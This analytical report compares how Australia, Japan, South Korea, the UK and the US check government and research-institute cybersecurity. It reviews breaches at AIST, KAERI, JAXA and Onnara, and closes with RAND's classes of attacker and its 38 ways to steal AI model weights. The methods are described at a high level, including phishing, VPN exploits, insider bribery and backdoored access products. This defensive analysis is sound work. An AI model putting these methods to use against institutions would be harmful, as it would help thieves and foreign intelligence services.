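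Another eight had received the rating for three consecutive years. They included the National Research Council of Science & Technology, which oversees 23 government-funded institutes, and the National Information Society Agency, which works on AI. In all, 16 of the 63 institutions, or 25 per cent, had fallen short for three or four years in a row.

Six of the eight institutes with the longest records of failure belong to a larger parent institution. The Institute for Basic Science, for example, is under KAIST, and the brain institute is under a science university in Daegu. The parent institutions may have concentrated on their own networks and left these institutes to manage theirs with few staff.

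Jo's staffing figures support that explanation. The green technology institute had no dedicated security employee during the five years he examined, and one person handled security alongside other duties. The national toxicology institute had one dedicated employee, as did the National Research Council throughout the five years. One specialist cannot install urgent patches, watch the logs, review every purchase and prepare for an inspection, and has no dedicated colleague to cover absences.

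The ministry's 2021 plan promised at least two dedicated employees, but these numbers suggest that either the minimum did not apply to these institutions or they had not met it.

Jo also cited a national white paper on information security to argue that staffing was getting worse across the public sector. In 2024, 54 per cent of security departments in public institutions had between one and four people, up from 41 per cent in 2022. The increase could mean that departments shrank, but it could also mean that institutions without a security department set up small ones, which would be an improvement.

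Jo based his analysis on the ministry's own ratings, so the ministry had little reason to dispute them. But he was criticizing the ministry's supervision, and he highlighted the worst results. His figures do not show which security measures the institutes lacked or how far below the pass mark they fell. An institute could have been rated inadequate for missing paperwork, an unprotected server, or both. The ratings are still strong evidence about oversight, because the ministry found the same institutions inadequate year after year and did not get them to improve. Jo called this a structural failure of management and supervision, and asked for more money and staff.

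### The case for and against an intelligence service as inspector

The South Korean government's main argument for putting the NIS in charge is the agency's knowledge of attackers. According to So Jeong Kim, the government chose the NIS to lead the response to cyberthreats because it collects and distributes information about foreign and domestic hacking groups. The NIS can warn an institute about a technique that a North Korean group used elsewhere the week before. An ordinary auditor would probably learn about the technique only after someone published a report.

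The NIS's authority is another advantage, because a ministry will find it harder to dismiss a grade that goes to the cabinet than advice from an agency with no power over it. The NIS also has a say before a public body installs new equipment, when problems are easier to fix.

Central agencies and local governments objected when the NIS proposed an amendment in late 2023 to strengthen its powers under the decree. According to Daum News' *The government concerns about the NIS’s enforcement ordinance to increase cybersecurity*, they asked the NIS to keep on-site visits to a minimum and to drop the step of confirming that a body has corrected its problems. They also wanted to know in advance when the NIS would test their systems for weaknesses and which ones it would test.

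These requests would have made the inspections easier to pass and less useful. A body that knows the date can tidy up beforehand, and without a return visit the NIS would have to take the body's word that it had fixed a fault. The complaint about the burden is stronger at an institute with only one security employee, who must stop protecting the network to show the inspectors around it.

The lawmaker Yoon Gun-young objected more broadly, accusing the NIS of using cybersecurity as a pretext to expand its authority indiscriminately and urging it to abandon the amendment. In response to privacy concerns, the NIS said the data protection authority had reviewed and agreed to the original draft.

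The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, has criticised the part of the decree that lets the NIS track and disable hackers' bases abroad before they attack. It argues that a presidential decree cannot authorise such measures without a basis in an act of parliament, and points out that Japan passed a law with safeguards for similar powers in May 2025. The criticism does not concern inspections of research institutes, but the NIS carries those out under the same decree, and a scientist with foreign colleagues may hesitate to give it access to a laboratory's network.

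Kim attributes public distrust of the NIS to its controversial role under earlier governments and to fears of domestic surveillance. This distrust has helped to block a general cybersecurity law since 2006, so the public, private and military sectors manage cybersecurity separately under different rules. When a research institute develops a technology with a company, the institute follows the NIS's guidelines while the company follows the science ministry's rules for the private sector. An attacker could steal the technology by breaching whichever partner is less secure.

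The National AI Strategy Committee objects that the checks are closed and infrequent. It says South Korea's security schemes, including the NIS evaluation, rely on fixed checklists and cannot keep up with attackers who change their methods throughout the year. It cites KT, LG Uplus and Coupang, which all suffered incidents in 2025 despite holding the government's security certificate for the private sector. In October 2025, the interior ministry acknowledged that intruders had also got into the government's administrative network. The NIS investigates public-sector breaches of this kind, although it wrote the rules and therefore has a conflict of interest.

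The committee wants public bodies to let outside security researchers look for flaws throughout the year, then fix the flaws and publish the details. South Korean law currently makes it an offence to break into a network, even to help. The committee cites a 2016 trial in which 1,410 hackers found 138 valid flaws in US Defense Department systems in 24 days, for about $75,000 in rewards. It planned to run a Korean trial in the second half of 2026, with perhaps five to ten organisations and the NIS in charge of the public sector, and then make the scheme compulsory for public bodies.

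Such a scheme would make it harder for an institute to conceal a weakness, or for the NIS to overlook one. However, each body would decide which systems the researchers may attack. The US Defense Department excludes its internal networks and classified systems, and a Korean institute would probably exclude the network that holds its unpublished work.

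## Does outside checking work better than self-assessment?

Outside checking measures government agencies' security more accurately than self-assessment does, but there is much less evidence that it improves their security. Inspectors and auditors in Australia and South Korea have reported similar failures year after year. Agencies seem to fix these failures mainly when someone with authority demands it and they have the staff and money to do so.

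Of the three countries, Australia relies most on self-assessment.

| | Australia | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | ASD; the PSPF makes them compulsory | Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, supported by NCO | NIS |
| Who checks? | Each body assesses itself; ASD surveys them; ANAO audits a few | NCO, or IPA for independent administrative agencies; the Board of Audit separately | NIS, after a self-assessment; the science ministry separately inspects its institutes |
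| How often? | Self-assessment and survey yearly; audits irregularly | The Basic Act sets no interval | NIS evaluates yearly |
| Does anyone test systems? | ASD scans internet-facing systems; ANAO tests controls at the bodies it audits | Yes, through penetration tests | Yes, through NIS inspections and tests |
| Does anyone name bodies? | ANAO does; ASD and Home Affairs do not | Seldom | NIS names the worst performers |
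| What follows a failure? | Recommendations, but no penalty | Recommendations, but no penalty for the agency | A report to the cabinet and a lower score in the body's management evaluation |

### The argument for outside checking

The argument for outside checking is that agencies overstate their own compliance, outside assessors find where they fall short, and exposure or a penalty makes the agencies fix it. If any part of this is wrong, a government can pay for inspections without becoming safer.

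Good evidence shows that bodies overstate their compliance. ANAO's 2021 audit found some doing so, and British reviewers later found the same tendency across many departments. But some of the errors may be honest. ANAO found that the two agencies behind the Australian scheme disagreed about how ASD's maturity levels matched the separate grades in the PSPF. The Attorney-General's Department thought the two lowest PSPF grades generally corresponded to ASD's Levels 1 and 2, while ASD thought those grades showed a body's progress towards Level 3. The agencies had not resolved this by December 2020, two years after the revised PSPF took effect.

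Self-assessment can also be rigorous. According to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), the Australian tax office periodically assesses its Essential Eight controls using a set method and quality checks, and requires its contractors to report on theirs.

Outside reviewers can find errors in self-assessments, but only if they examine evidence. The Attorney-General's Department read every self-assessment for 2018–19 and sent 78 requests for more information, including two to itself. It was checking that the reports were complete, so it could not have caught one that was complete but false. Automated tools can help check some controls. ASD built one that examines a computer's settings and patches, and another that tries to bypass application control. But the first tool cannot assess multi-factor authentication or administrator privileges, the two strategies on which Australian bodies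 scored lowest in 2025.

The claim that exposure leads to repairs has the weakest support. By early 2021, after seven years of audits, only 24 per cent of the bodies that ANAO had examined complied with the Top Four. ANAO mostly audited different bodies each time, so this figure does not show that individual bodies failed to improve. However, the government's response to one recommendation suggests that audits had little effect. In 2018 ANAO recommended that the three agencies responsible for cyber policy set up a programme to verify self-assessments. The Attorney-General's Department later told its audit committee that it had done this by revising the self-assessment model, and ASD told its committee that its survey and its help for agencies met the recommendation. In 2021 ANAO found that nobody was verifying the self-assessments. The department said it lacked the technical skill, and ASD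 said verification was not its responsibility.

Another Australian check did produce a response. In 2017 the government hired a security company, Hivint, to scan agencies' internet-facing systems. Hivint found widespread poor practice, and department heads then had to tell ASD how they would manage the risks. Their plans promised improvements within three to six months. ANAO found no such requirement for bodies that reported poor compliance with the compulsory strategies.

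South Korea's public agencies have better NIS grades than its ministries, which suggests that consequences matter. But some of the institutions that the science ministry rated "insufficient" year after year had one security specialist or none. Such institutions may lack the staff to act on the findings, even if they accept them all.

### The United Kingdom's GovAssure scheme

The United Kingdom moved from self-reporting to outside verification in 2023. Before that, departments assessed themselves each year against minimum standards, without independent checks. The Government Security Group, the Cabinet Office unit in charge, used these self-assessments to estimate that 25 per cent of government organisations met the standards in 2022. The National Audit Office, Britain's public auditor, called the data "limited and subjective" in *Government cyber resilience* (2025).

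The replacement, GovAssure, has five stages:

1. The department describes its work, the threats it faces and its essential services.
2. It identifies the critical systems behind those services and chooses which to assess. It agrees with the Government Security Group whether each must meet a "baseline" or a stricter "enhanced" set of outcomes.
3. It assesses those systems itself and gathers evidence.
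4. An independent assessor reviews the self-assessment and the evidence.
5. The assessor recommends improvements, and the department agrees a plan to make them.

GovAssure keeps self-assessment but adds a reviewer to check it. It is also more risk-based than the Essential Eight mandate, because it can require likely targets to meet the stricter set of outcomes.

In the first year, from April 2023 to July 2024, 35 organisations assessed 72 systems, and independent assessors reviewed 58 of them. *Government cyber resilience* reports that departments had largely overestimated their resilience when assessing themselves, particularly those with the weakest security. The assessors found widespread weaknesses in basic tasks, such as keeping track of equipment, monitoring systems for attacks and planning a response. In April 2024 the Government Security Group told ministers that the risk to government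 was "extremely high".

The follow-up was slower. Departments had agreed improvement plans by August 2024, but by November the Government Security Group had not asked for progress reports. Departments could not confirm whether they had the money for their plans until the 2025 spending review ended. Staff shortages added to the delay. In several departments, more than half of cybersecurity jobs were vacant in 2023–24.

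In January 2026, ministers conceded in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) that the government would miss an earlier strategy's target of making all its organisations resilient to known flaws and attack methods by 2030. The plan makes the most senior official in each organisation personally accountable for its cyber risk. A new group of officials will question those who manage the risk badly and can refer serious cases upwards. The government also plans to stop departments from diverting money from critical and outdated systems. These measures address the weak follow-up to GovAssure's first year, although the plan allows until March 2027 to set them up.

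The British government is also changing who does the checking. In the 2025/26 round, organisations had either an independent review or a peer review, according to the Government Security Group's *GovAssure newsletters and updates*. From 2026/27, only companies approved under a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre, the national technical authority, may carry out the independent reviews.

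A minister credited GovAssure with an "unprecedented picture" of the government's resilience, in a statement republished on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2026). That is an improvement on the old self-reports. But the action plan still described the government's weaknesses using first-year results, which cannot show whether departments have since fixed them.

### CMMC certification in the United States

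The US Defense Department can deny a contract to a company that fails a security check. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to meet 110 requirements from a NIST standard. From late 2020, many also had to give the department a self-assessed score between minus 203 and 110.

Some scores were badly wrong. According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021, and an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was minus 142. The company did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

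The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is meant to catch such errors before the department awards a contract. Under the department's 2024 programme rule, it has three levels:

- Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and companies assess themselves every year.
- Level 2 has the 110 NIST requirements. A few companies may assess themselves, but most need an accredited private assessor every three years.
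- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive work, and government assessors check them every three years.

At every level, a senior company official must confirm each year that the company still complies. A false statement can lead to a fraud case. At Level 2, a company that scores at least 88 out of 110 and has only minor gaps left may receive a conditional certificate. It then has 180 days to close those gaps.

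The department began putting CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025, but the first phase relies mainly on self-assessment. Under the published schedule, Level 2 work will generally require outside certification from 10 November 2026, and the scheme will apply in full two years later. It is therefore too early to tell whether certified companies lose less data.

Under CMMC, the company being assessed pays its assessor, which creates a conflict of interest that government inspections avoid. The rules bar assessors from certifying companies they have recently advised, but an assessor may still want repeat business. CMMC's penalty of lost contracts is also hard to copy within government, because a government cannot replace its tax office for failing an audit the way a defence department can switch suppliers. A research institute that depends on outside contracts is closer to the contractor's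 position.

### Should governments name the bodies that fail?

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and the Attorney-General's Department told the Australian National Audit Office that publishing each body's results would give attackers a "heat map of vulnerabilities". ASD had information that attackers choose networks with known weaknesses, and had seen them move between connected networks to attack the weakest one. Publishing results could also make self-reports less honest, since a body that expects bad publicity has more reason to overstate its security. A small institute also cannot quickly fix an outdated system just because its poor result is public.

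The secrecy extends to parliament. When parliamentarians asked individual bodies about their compliance in late 2020, the Attorney-General's Department emailed security officers across government a suggested reply saying that publishing the answers could increase an agency's risk of attack.

In 2017, a parliamentary committee asked for yearly reports on agencies' cybersecurity. It also wanted ASD's survey to become compulsory; only 30 to 40 per cent of bodies had been completing it. The government made the survey compulsory for non-corporate bodies and began publishing combined results. ANAO concluded that parliament still could not hold individual bodies to account. It argued that if parliament could not do this, the government needed strong internal accountability, but it found that ministers had no framework for judging whether a self-assessment was sound.

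Supporters of publication can also argue that secrecy hides more from parliament than from a foreign intelligence service, which can scan an agency's internet-facing systems itself. ASD's evidence concerns attackers who exploit known weaknesses, and a grade of "poor" does not reveal a specific weakness. South Korea's NIS names the worst performers and gives only general reasons for their grades. Even this information could help an attacker, and naming has not reliably led to improvement, since most of the bodies graded "poor" in 2025 had received the same grade the year before.

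On balance, there is a stronger case for publishing a broad grade than for publishing the findings behind it. ANAO already does something similar by naming the bodies it audits but giving them the technical details privately. A government could also give bodies a few months to fix their worst flaws before publishing their grades. A company deciding whether to lend an institute an unpublished AI model would need to know more than the grade, but the institute could share its full results with the company in confidence.

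### When the score becomes the target

When a grade affects budgets or careers, a body has a reason to raise it even if doing so adds little security. One way is to do what is easiest to count. The Attorney-General's Department found that bodies with low ratings often chose the easier strategies first. ASD's scoring limits the benefit of this approach, because a body's overall level cannot be higher than the level of its weakest strategy.

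Agencies can produce documents more easily than they can change their behaviour. In ASD's 2025 survey, 90 per cent of bodies had an incident response plan and 82 per cent had a cybersecurity strategy, but only 35 per cent said they had reported at least half of the incidents on their networks to ASD. Britain's new targets also involve documents. By March 2027, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wants every department to have a local cybersecurity strategy and 75 per cent of organisations to have an actively managed list of risks, but a department could meet both targets without fixing any servers.

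An organisation being assessed can also limit what the assessor sees. According to guidance from UK Government Security, organisations decide how many systems to assess each year under GovAssure. Most chose between one and three in the first year, and the Government Security Group had not tried to count the number of critical systems. The group also left out outdated systems, because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them. Departments reported at least 228 such systems in March 2024 and had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of them. Outdated systems made the October 2023 attack on the British Library worse. The library's old network design gave the intruders wider access than a modern one would have, and its old applications had increased the amount of personal data on the network.

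In a more serious case, the US Justice Department alleged that the Georgia Institute of Technology had given the Defense Department a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment that did not cover the systems used for its defence research. The university settled for $875,000 in 2025, without a finding of liability.

Narrowing the scope of an assessment can be good security practice if all the valuable data is moved onto the assessed machines. A laboratory might put its sensitive designs on a few isolated machines, protect those machines well and have only them assessed. The assessor then needs to check that no copies remain on the laboratory's other computers.

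Emergency drills are easy to carry out as a formality. A body can announce the date, choose a fault it knows how to fix and record a success. The NIS found that many South Korean bodies held drills as a formality, and departments in Britain made little use of the National Cyber Security Centre's help with rehearsing their response plans. An inspector who asks only whether a drill took place will give a staged one full marks. It is more useful to ask what went wrong and what the body has changed since.

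## Do baselines stop state intrusions into research institutes?

Baselines can stop the ordinary methods that state-backed intruders often use. Several well-documented breaches of Japanese and South Korean public bodies began with a guessed password, a stolen login or a flaw that the vendor had probably already announced. But baselines do little against an intruder who knows an unpublished flaw, or an employee who already has access. There is little good evidence of how much baselines reduce intrusions overall.

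It is often unclear whether a state was responsible for an intrusion. South Korea's intelligence service blames North Korea for the breach of the country's atomic energy institute, but Japan's space agency named no attacker in its report. AIST, Japan's industrial science institute, could not tell which country its intruder worked from. It is disputed whether China or North Korea broke into the South Korean government's work system.

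### Five break-ins and an insider

AIST published an unusually full account of its own breach, *産総研の情報システムに対する不正なアクセスに関する報告* (2018). The intrusion lasted from 27 October 2017 to 10 February 2018. Staff could open their cloud-hosted email from anywhere with only a password. The intruder tried passwords on about 8,000 accounts and had got into 100 by the end of December. Most of those 100 had passwords that followed a line of keys across the keyboard. In early November the intruder tried some of the stolen logins on AIST's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach the internal network from outside, but failed because the VPN also required a one-time code. Six weeks later the intruder found another way in, through a rented web server that a research centre used to control machines inside AIST. From there the intruder reached a contractor's server that held administrators' passwords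 unencrypted, and then the directory of all staff accounts. The intruder may have stolen or viewed 120 items of unpublished research, none of them in AIST's highest confidentiality class.

A second proof of identity for email would have blocked the first step. AIST had required one for access from outside but dropped the requirement when it moved email to the cloud, despite a warning in its own security committee. AIST described this as a design made without an adequate risk assessment, not as a breach of its rules. Australia's current Level 1 would have required the second proof. Other failures did break AIST's rules, which it had based on the government's common standards. The rules required AIST to check regularly that contractors were carrying out their security duties, but it had not checked some of the contractors involved. One of them ran a server whose operating system no longer received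 patches. Several research departments also used cheap storage devices with known, unpatched flaws.

In May 2021 an intruder entered the internal network of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) through a flaw in its VPN server. *North Korean hackers breach South Korea's atomic research agency through VPN bug* (Cimpanu, 2021) reports that 13 internet addresses exploited the flaw, one of them linked to Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Intelligence Agency Confirms North Korean Cyberattacks*, the NIS told lawmakers that the institute was exposed for 12 days and that its "most sensitive information", a term the NIS did not define, was not affected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean nuclear research center* (2021) gives a milder account, in which the institute removed the malicious code before it ran. KAERI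 installed a security update on the VPN after the attack, according to Bong-su Kim's *Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute Admits 'Hacking' Incident*. Prompt patching would have kept the intruder out if the vendor had already released that update, but no patching rule would have helped if the update came out only after the attack. Australia's rules set a deadline for installing such a patch, whereas South Korea's reviews concentrate on equipment before it goes into service.

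JAXA, Japan's space agency, learned from an outside organisation in October 2023 that an intruder was in its network. In *Report on Unauthorized Access at JAXA* (2024), the agency concluded that the intruder had probably entered through a flaw in a VPN device, very likely one already announced. Jiji Press' *JAXA Hit by Cyberattacks Even after Countermeasures* dates the attack to June, about four months before JAXA learned of it. The intruder stole account details and used them to log in to JAXA's Microsoft 365 service, where it obtained personal information and material about work with outside organisations. JAXA stored sensitive information about launch vehicles and satellite operations on other systems. If the vendor released a fix when it announced the flaw, installing it quickly would probably have prevented the breach. The common standards set no deadline for patching, so JAXA may have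 patched too slowly without clearly breaking a rule.

Intruders got into JAXA's network several more times from January 2024, in some cases through zero-day flaws, for which the vendor did not yet have a fix. By then JAXA had tightened its monitoring of traffic inside the network and its procedure for dealing with new flaws. It says it detected these intrusions and lost no information, so other measures seem to have limited the damage after the outer defences failed. However, this account comes from JAXA's own investigation, and the agency could have missed another intruder, as it did for months in 2023.

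The breach of Onnara, the system South Korean officials use to handle documents and communicate between ministries, is a useful test of the Korean rules because the NIS sets requirements for both ministries and research institutes, though the breach did not start at an institute. Intruders had access from September 2022 to July 2025, according to Korea Herald's *E-government holes* (2025). They connected through the government's VPN for remote workers, using stolen certificates, files that prove an official's identity. About 650 certificates had leaked, along with 12 users' passwords. Only three of the certificates were still valid, according to Lokmat Times' *South Korea tightens security measures after detecting signs of hacking*. The interior ministry presumed that careless users had let them leak from internet-connected computers, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of the Interior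 and Safety*.

A certificate stored as a file is weak proof of identity because a thief can copy it. The ministry added a phone check to the VPN on 4 August 2025, after the intrusion was discovered. The NIS guidelines that require multi-factor authentication for remote workers took effect in May 2026, so the baseline probably did not require a stronger login at the time of the intrusion. The system had recorded many failed logins without raising an alert. Network separation did not keep the intruders out because the VPN was an approved route across the boundary. The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government But Was It Really North Korea* (2025) describes custom tools for automating work inside Onnara, which suggests that the intruders planned to stay.

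AIST's second case involved no break-in. In February 2025 a Tokyo court convicted a former senior researcher of leaking technology to a Chinese company, according to Zhang and Tseng's *Chinese Researcher Convicted in Japan for Leaking Tech Secrets to Chinese Firm* (2025), which cites the Asahi Shimbun. He received a suspended prison sentence and a fine of 2 million yen. The allegations concerned research data on fluorine compounds, according to Chemistry World. He had worked at AIST since 2002 and also became a professor at a Beijing university in 2006, according to DW's *Japan: Data leak case sparks concern over foreign scientists* (2023). The recipient was a company, so the conviction does not show that a state ordered the leak. Patching and stronger logins do not stop a researcher from using his own account to take data from his own work. Rules on outside jobs, limits on who can reach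 each project's files, and checks on data leaving the institute might have helped. The Essential Eight contains no rules on outside jobs or outgoing data. Japan's standards call for institutes to classify their data and control access, but a researcher needs access to his own results.

### Which measures were missing?

Some of these cases fit more than one category, because the intruder needed several weaknesses.

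| Breach | Measure that would have helped | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AIST, 2017–18 | Checks on contractors | Required but missing |
| AIST, 2017–18 | Second proof of identity for email | Apparently outside the baseline |
| KAERI, 2021 | Prompt patching of the VPN | Missing, if the update was already available |
| JAXA, 2023 | Prompt patching of the VPN | Required without a deadline; probably missing |
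| JAXA, 2024 | Nothing at the point of entry, for the zero-day attacks | Attacker got past working measures |
| Onnara, 2022–25 | Login proof that a thief cannot copy | Probably outside the baseline |
| AIST insider | Limits on outside jobs and outgoing data | Largely outside the baseline |

Enforcing existing baselines would have prevented only some of these losses. Better compliance would have made the most difference at JAXA in 2023 and perhaps at KAERI. At AIST, it would have removed some of the intruder's later steps, but checking every contractor would not have protected the institute's email from password guessing. In the Onnara and insider cases, the rules themselves needed to cover more.

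The baselines also differ in which weaknesses they prohibit. The weakness that let attackers guess AIST's email passwords would have broken the rules in Australia, but apparently not in Japan. An institute that follows its own country's baseline may therefore lack a measure that another government considers basic.

State-backed groups do use methods that baselines address. In March 2025 the NIS described three kinds of North Korean attack: through IT contractors, through software flaws and through careless security management. In October 2024, according to Asia Economy's *North Korean Hacking Group Targets IT Service Firms to Steal Confidential Information*, a group broke into the email of an employee at a company that maintained a local government's network, found server logins there and used them to try to steal administrative data. The intruder at AIST had probably also found a server's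 password in an employee's email. The NIS recommended stronger logins, security patches and keeping administrator accounts off the internet, measures that an Australian agency working towards Level 2 would recognise.

### The 85 per cent claim

ASD used to say that the Top Four would stop at least 85 per cent of the intrusions it responded to. The figure was ASD's judgement about its own past cases, not a comparison of intrusion rates at agencies with and without the Top Four.

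That kind of judgement is useful for choosing which measures to introduce first, but less useful as a forecast, because attackers can change their methods when defences improve. The Top Four did not include multi-factor authentication, so they would not have stopped the password guessing at AIST or the use of stolen certificates to enter Onnara. Of the five break-ins described here, patching would probably have stopped the one at JAXA in 2023 and possibly the one at KAERI. Five cases are far too few to refute ASD's figure, and they come from other countries and later years, but they show how much such a figure depends on the methods attackers prefer.

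The claim also covers only the intrusions that ASD knew about, and intruders who avoid detection may differ from those who are caught. Suppose ASD handled 100 intrusions, of which the Top Four would have stopped 85, and another 100 went unnoticed, of which the Top Four would have stopped only 30. The true rate would then be 115 out of 200, or 57.5 per cent. The undetected group could include skilled spies, but it could also include clumsy intruders at agencies that kept no logs, so the claim could overstate or understate the true rate. A research institute worried about foreign intelligence services has more reason to fear the skilled intruders.

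Several victims have gone months without noticing intrusions. Intruders were in the online training system of South Korea's diplomatic academy from April 2025 until February 2026, when another authority told the foreign ministry about abnormal access, according to The Record's *Hackers were inside South Korea's diplomat training system for 9 months*.

| Breach | Time before the victim noticed | How it came to light |
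|---|---|---|
| AIST | Just over three months | An engineer happened to see a strange login to his own email |
| JAXA, 2023 | About four months | An outside organisation told JAXA |
| Diplomatic academy | About ten months | Another authority told the ministry |
| Onnara | Almost three years | The NIS found signs of access from outside |

Routine compliance checks uncovered none of these four intrusions. AIST audited its research departments every two years and scanned its internet-connected servers annually, but later admitted that the audits were formal interviews and the scans were generic. During the attack, a contractor twice told AIST that somebody was trying to guess passwords and that every attempt had failed. AIST believed the contractor and did not investigate further. If the engineer had not checked his own login history, the breach might have lasted much longer or never been counted.

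Incident totals have the same problem. The National AI Strategy Committee reports that recorded cyber incidents in South Korea rose 26 per cent, from 1,887 in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025. Attackers may have become more active, but victims may also have detected or reported more of the attacks. Likewise, an institute that improves its monitoring and then finds three intruders may be more secure than another that finds none.

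A study linking controls to incidents would need to measure each institute's controls before any breach, compare institutes that attract similar attackers, and search all of them equally hard for intruders. Otherwise, well-run institutes could look worse because they detect more intrusions, or better because they also have more money and newer equipment. Self-reported data would make the comparison less reliable.

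AIST's breach provides a small comparison that avoids some of these difficulties. Within a few days, the same intruder tried the same passwords on the institute's email system and its VPN. The intruder got into the email system, which required only a password, but not the VPN, which also required a one-time code. The code almost certainly made the difference, which is good evidence that requiring a second proof of identity works against stolen passwords. But the intruder then spent weeks looking for an unprotected way in and found one, so blocking one route did not prevent the breach. A state that wants something particular from an institute may find such a search well worth the time.

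### Patching deadlines and the speed of attack

Australia's deadlines for patching online services are 48 hours for urgent flaws and two weeks for others. Whether that is fast enough depends on how soon attackers act. The flaws in AIST's storage devices had been public for some time, so even a slow patching routine could have fixed them. JAXA's intruder in 2023 probably used a flaw that the manufacturer had already announced, but JAXA did not publish how many days passed between the announcement and the intrusion. No patching deadline could have helped against the zero-day attacks of 2024 or the one on NISC's own email system in 2023.

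KAERI was exposed for 12 days, so an agency that considered the flaw non-urgent could have suffered the entire intrusion without missing the two-week deadline. The deadline shortens to 48 hours once an exploit is known, but defenders may learn about an exploit only after it has been used in an attack, so the shorter deadline doesn't help the institutes attacked first.

Even a 48-hour deadline for installing fixes can be too long, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. If a fix appears on a Friday evening, a small institute may have nobody at work before the deadline expires on Sunday evening. South Korea's shared monitoring had the same weekend weakness in 2021. Bong-su Kim's *No Notification Due to 'Weekend' Despite North Korean Hacking* (2021) reports a lawmaker's finding that the monitoring centre for research institutes detected an attack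 on KAERI on a Saturday and, because it was the weekend, did not warn the institute until Monday. The centre had reported 1,488 suspected attacks in three years, all by email or text message. After the criticism, the science minister said the centre had also started telephoning institutes.

Patching also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. At JAXA, the intruder used stolen account details to enter another system, and those details would have kept working after JAXA repaired the VPN. An institute that patches late therefore has to search for signs of entry, replace passwords and cancel active logins. The Essential Eight sets deadlines for closing flaws, and an agency could meet them without doing any of this work.

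AI may further shorten the time institutes have to install fixes. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that the models' ability to carry out hacking tasks was ahead of the trend since 2024. Success in a test does not mean that a model could break into a well-defended institute, where it would face unfamiliar systems and people trying to stop it, but AI could speed up narrow technical tasks such as turning a published fix into a working attack. If that takes an attacker a few hours, a 48-hour deadline for installing the fix leaves most of two days for a break-in, and a two-week deadline offers very little protection to a targeted institute.

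South Korea's response refers to AI most directly. The National AI Strategy Committee cites fast, large-scale attacks that use AI and cloud computing as a reason to move away from one-off security checks. The president had called for a "paradigm shift" in digital security at a cabinet meeting in December 2025. The committee's plan to let outside researchers look for flaws all year could help institutes find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, but only if the institutes have enough staff to make the fixes.

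Japan's threat-hunting policy of July 2026 would help against zero-day attacks like those on JAXA, whether a person or an AI system carried them out. In Australia, the independent tests and simulated exercises in ASD Essentials could show whether an agency notices an intruder.

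## What does protecting model weights require?

To protect model weights from a determined state, the owner has to isolate the machines that hold the weights, limit and vet the people who use them, guard the building and restrict how fast data can leave, as well as keep intruders out of the office network. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concluded that no organisation could yet do all of this well enough to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

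Later work on AI security has built on that report's classes of attacker and levels of protection. RAND interviewed 32 people for the report. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and eight of those worked in security. The others were six government security officials, six security industry experts, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider threat specialists. Some AI companies had already promised to match their security to the danger of each model, but had not said exactly which measures they would take. RAND wanted to give companies and governments a common way to discuss such promises.

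### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind each operation, which it calls operational capacity (OC).

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
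| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

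An insider has far less money and expertise than a criminal group but already has access. RAND puts the two in one class because defending against either costs about the same, although each requires different measures.

RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The protection an institute needs therefore depends on which state is trying to steal its model and how badly that state wants it.

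The budgets cover a single operation and exclude what the attacker has already built. Suppose a previously unknown browser flaw costs $500,000 to find. A criminal group may have to spend that much on one theft, while an intelligence agency that found the flaw for an earlier operation can reuse it at little extra cost. RAND warns that defenders who add up the full price of an attack will overestimate how well that price deters a state.

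### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND lists 38 methods of attack, or attack vectors, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through an unpatched flaw
- stealing or guessing login details
- breaking the access control system itself
- going round the defences, for example by finding a less secure copy
- attacking AI software, or reconstructing a model from its answers
- reaching isolated systems, for example by wiretapping or by picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions
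- entering the premises or tampering with equipment
- compromising a supplier
- bribing, threatening or planting employees.

RAND included methods if it found evidence of their use in real attacks. It also included methods that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had secretly used.

The experts then helped RAND score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. Success means getting closer to the weights, so a score is not the probability of stealing them. RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 protection, unless the method targeted a particular defence.

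| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Training someone to get a job at the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Planting a backdoor in access control products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Eight of the 38 methods score 1 for the first three classes but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company can reasonably ignore these eight only if it expects attacks from criminals but not from states.

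Even a low score can mean a serious risk if attackers keep trying. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

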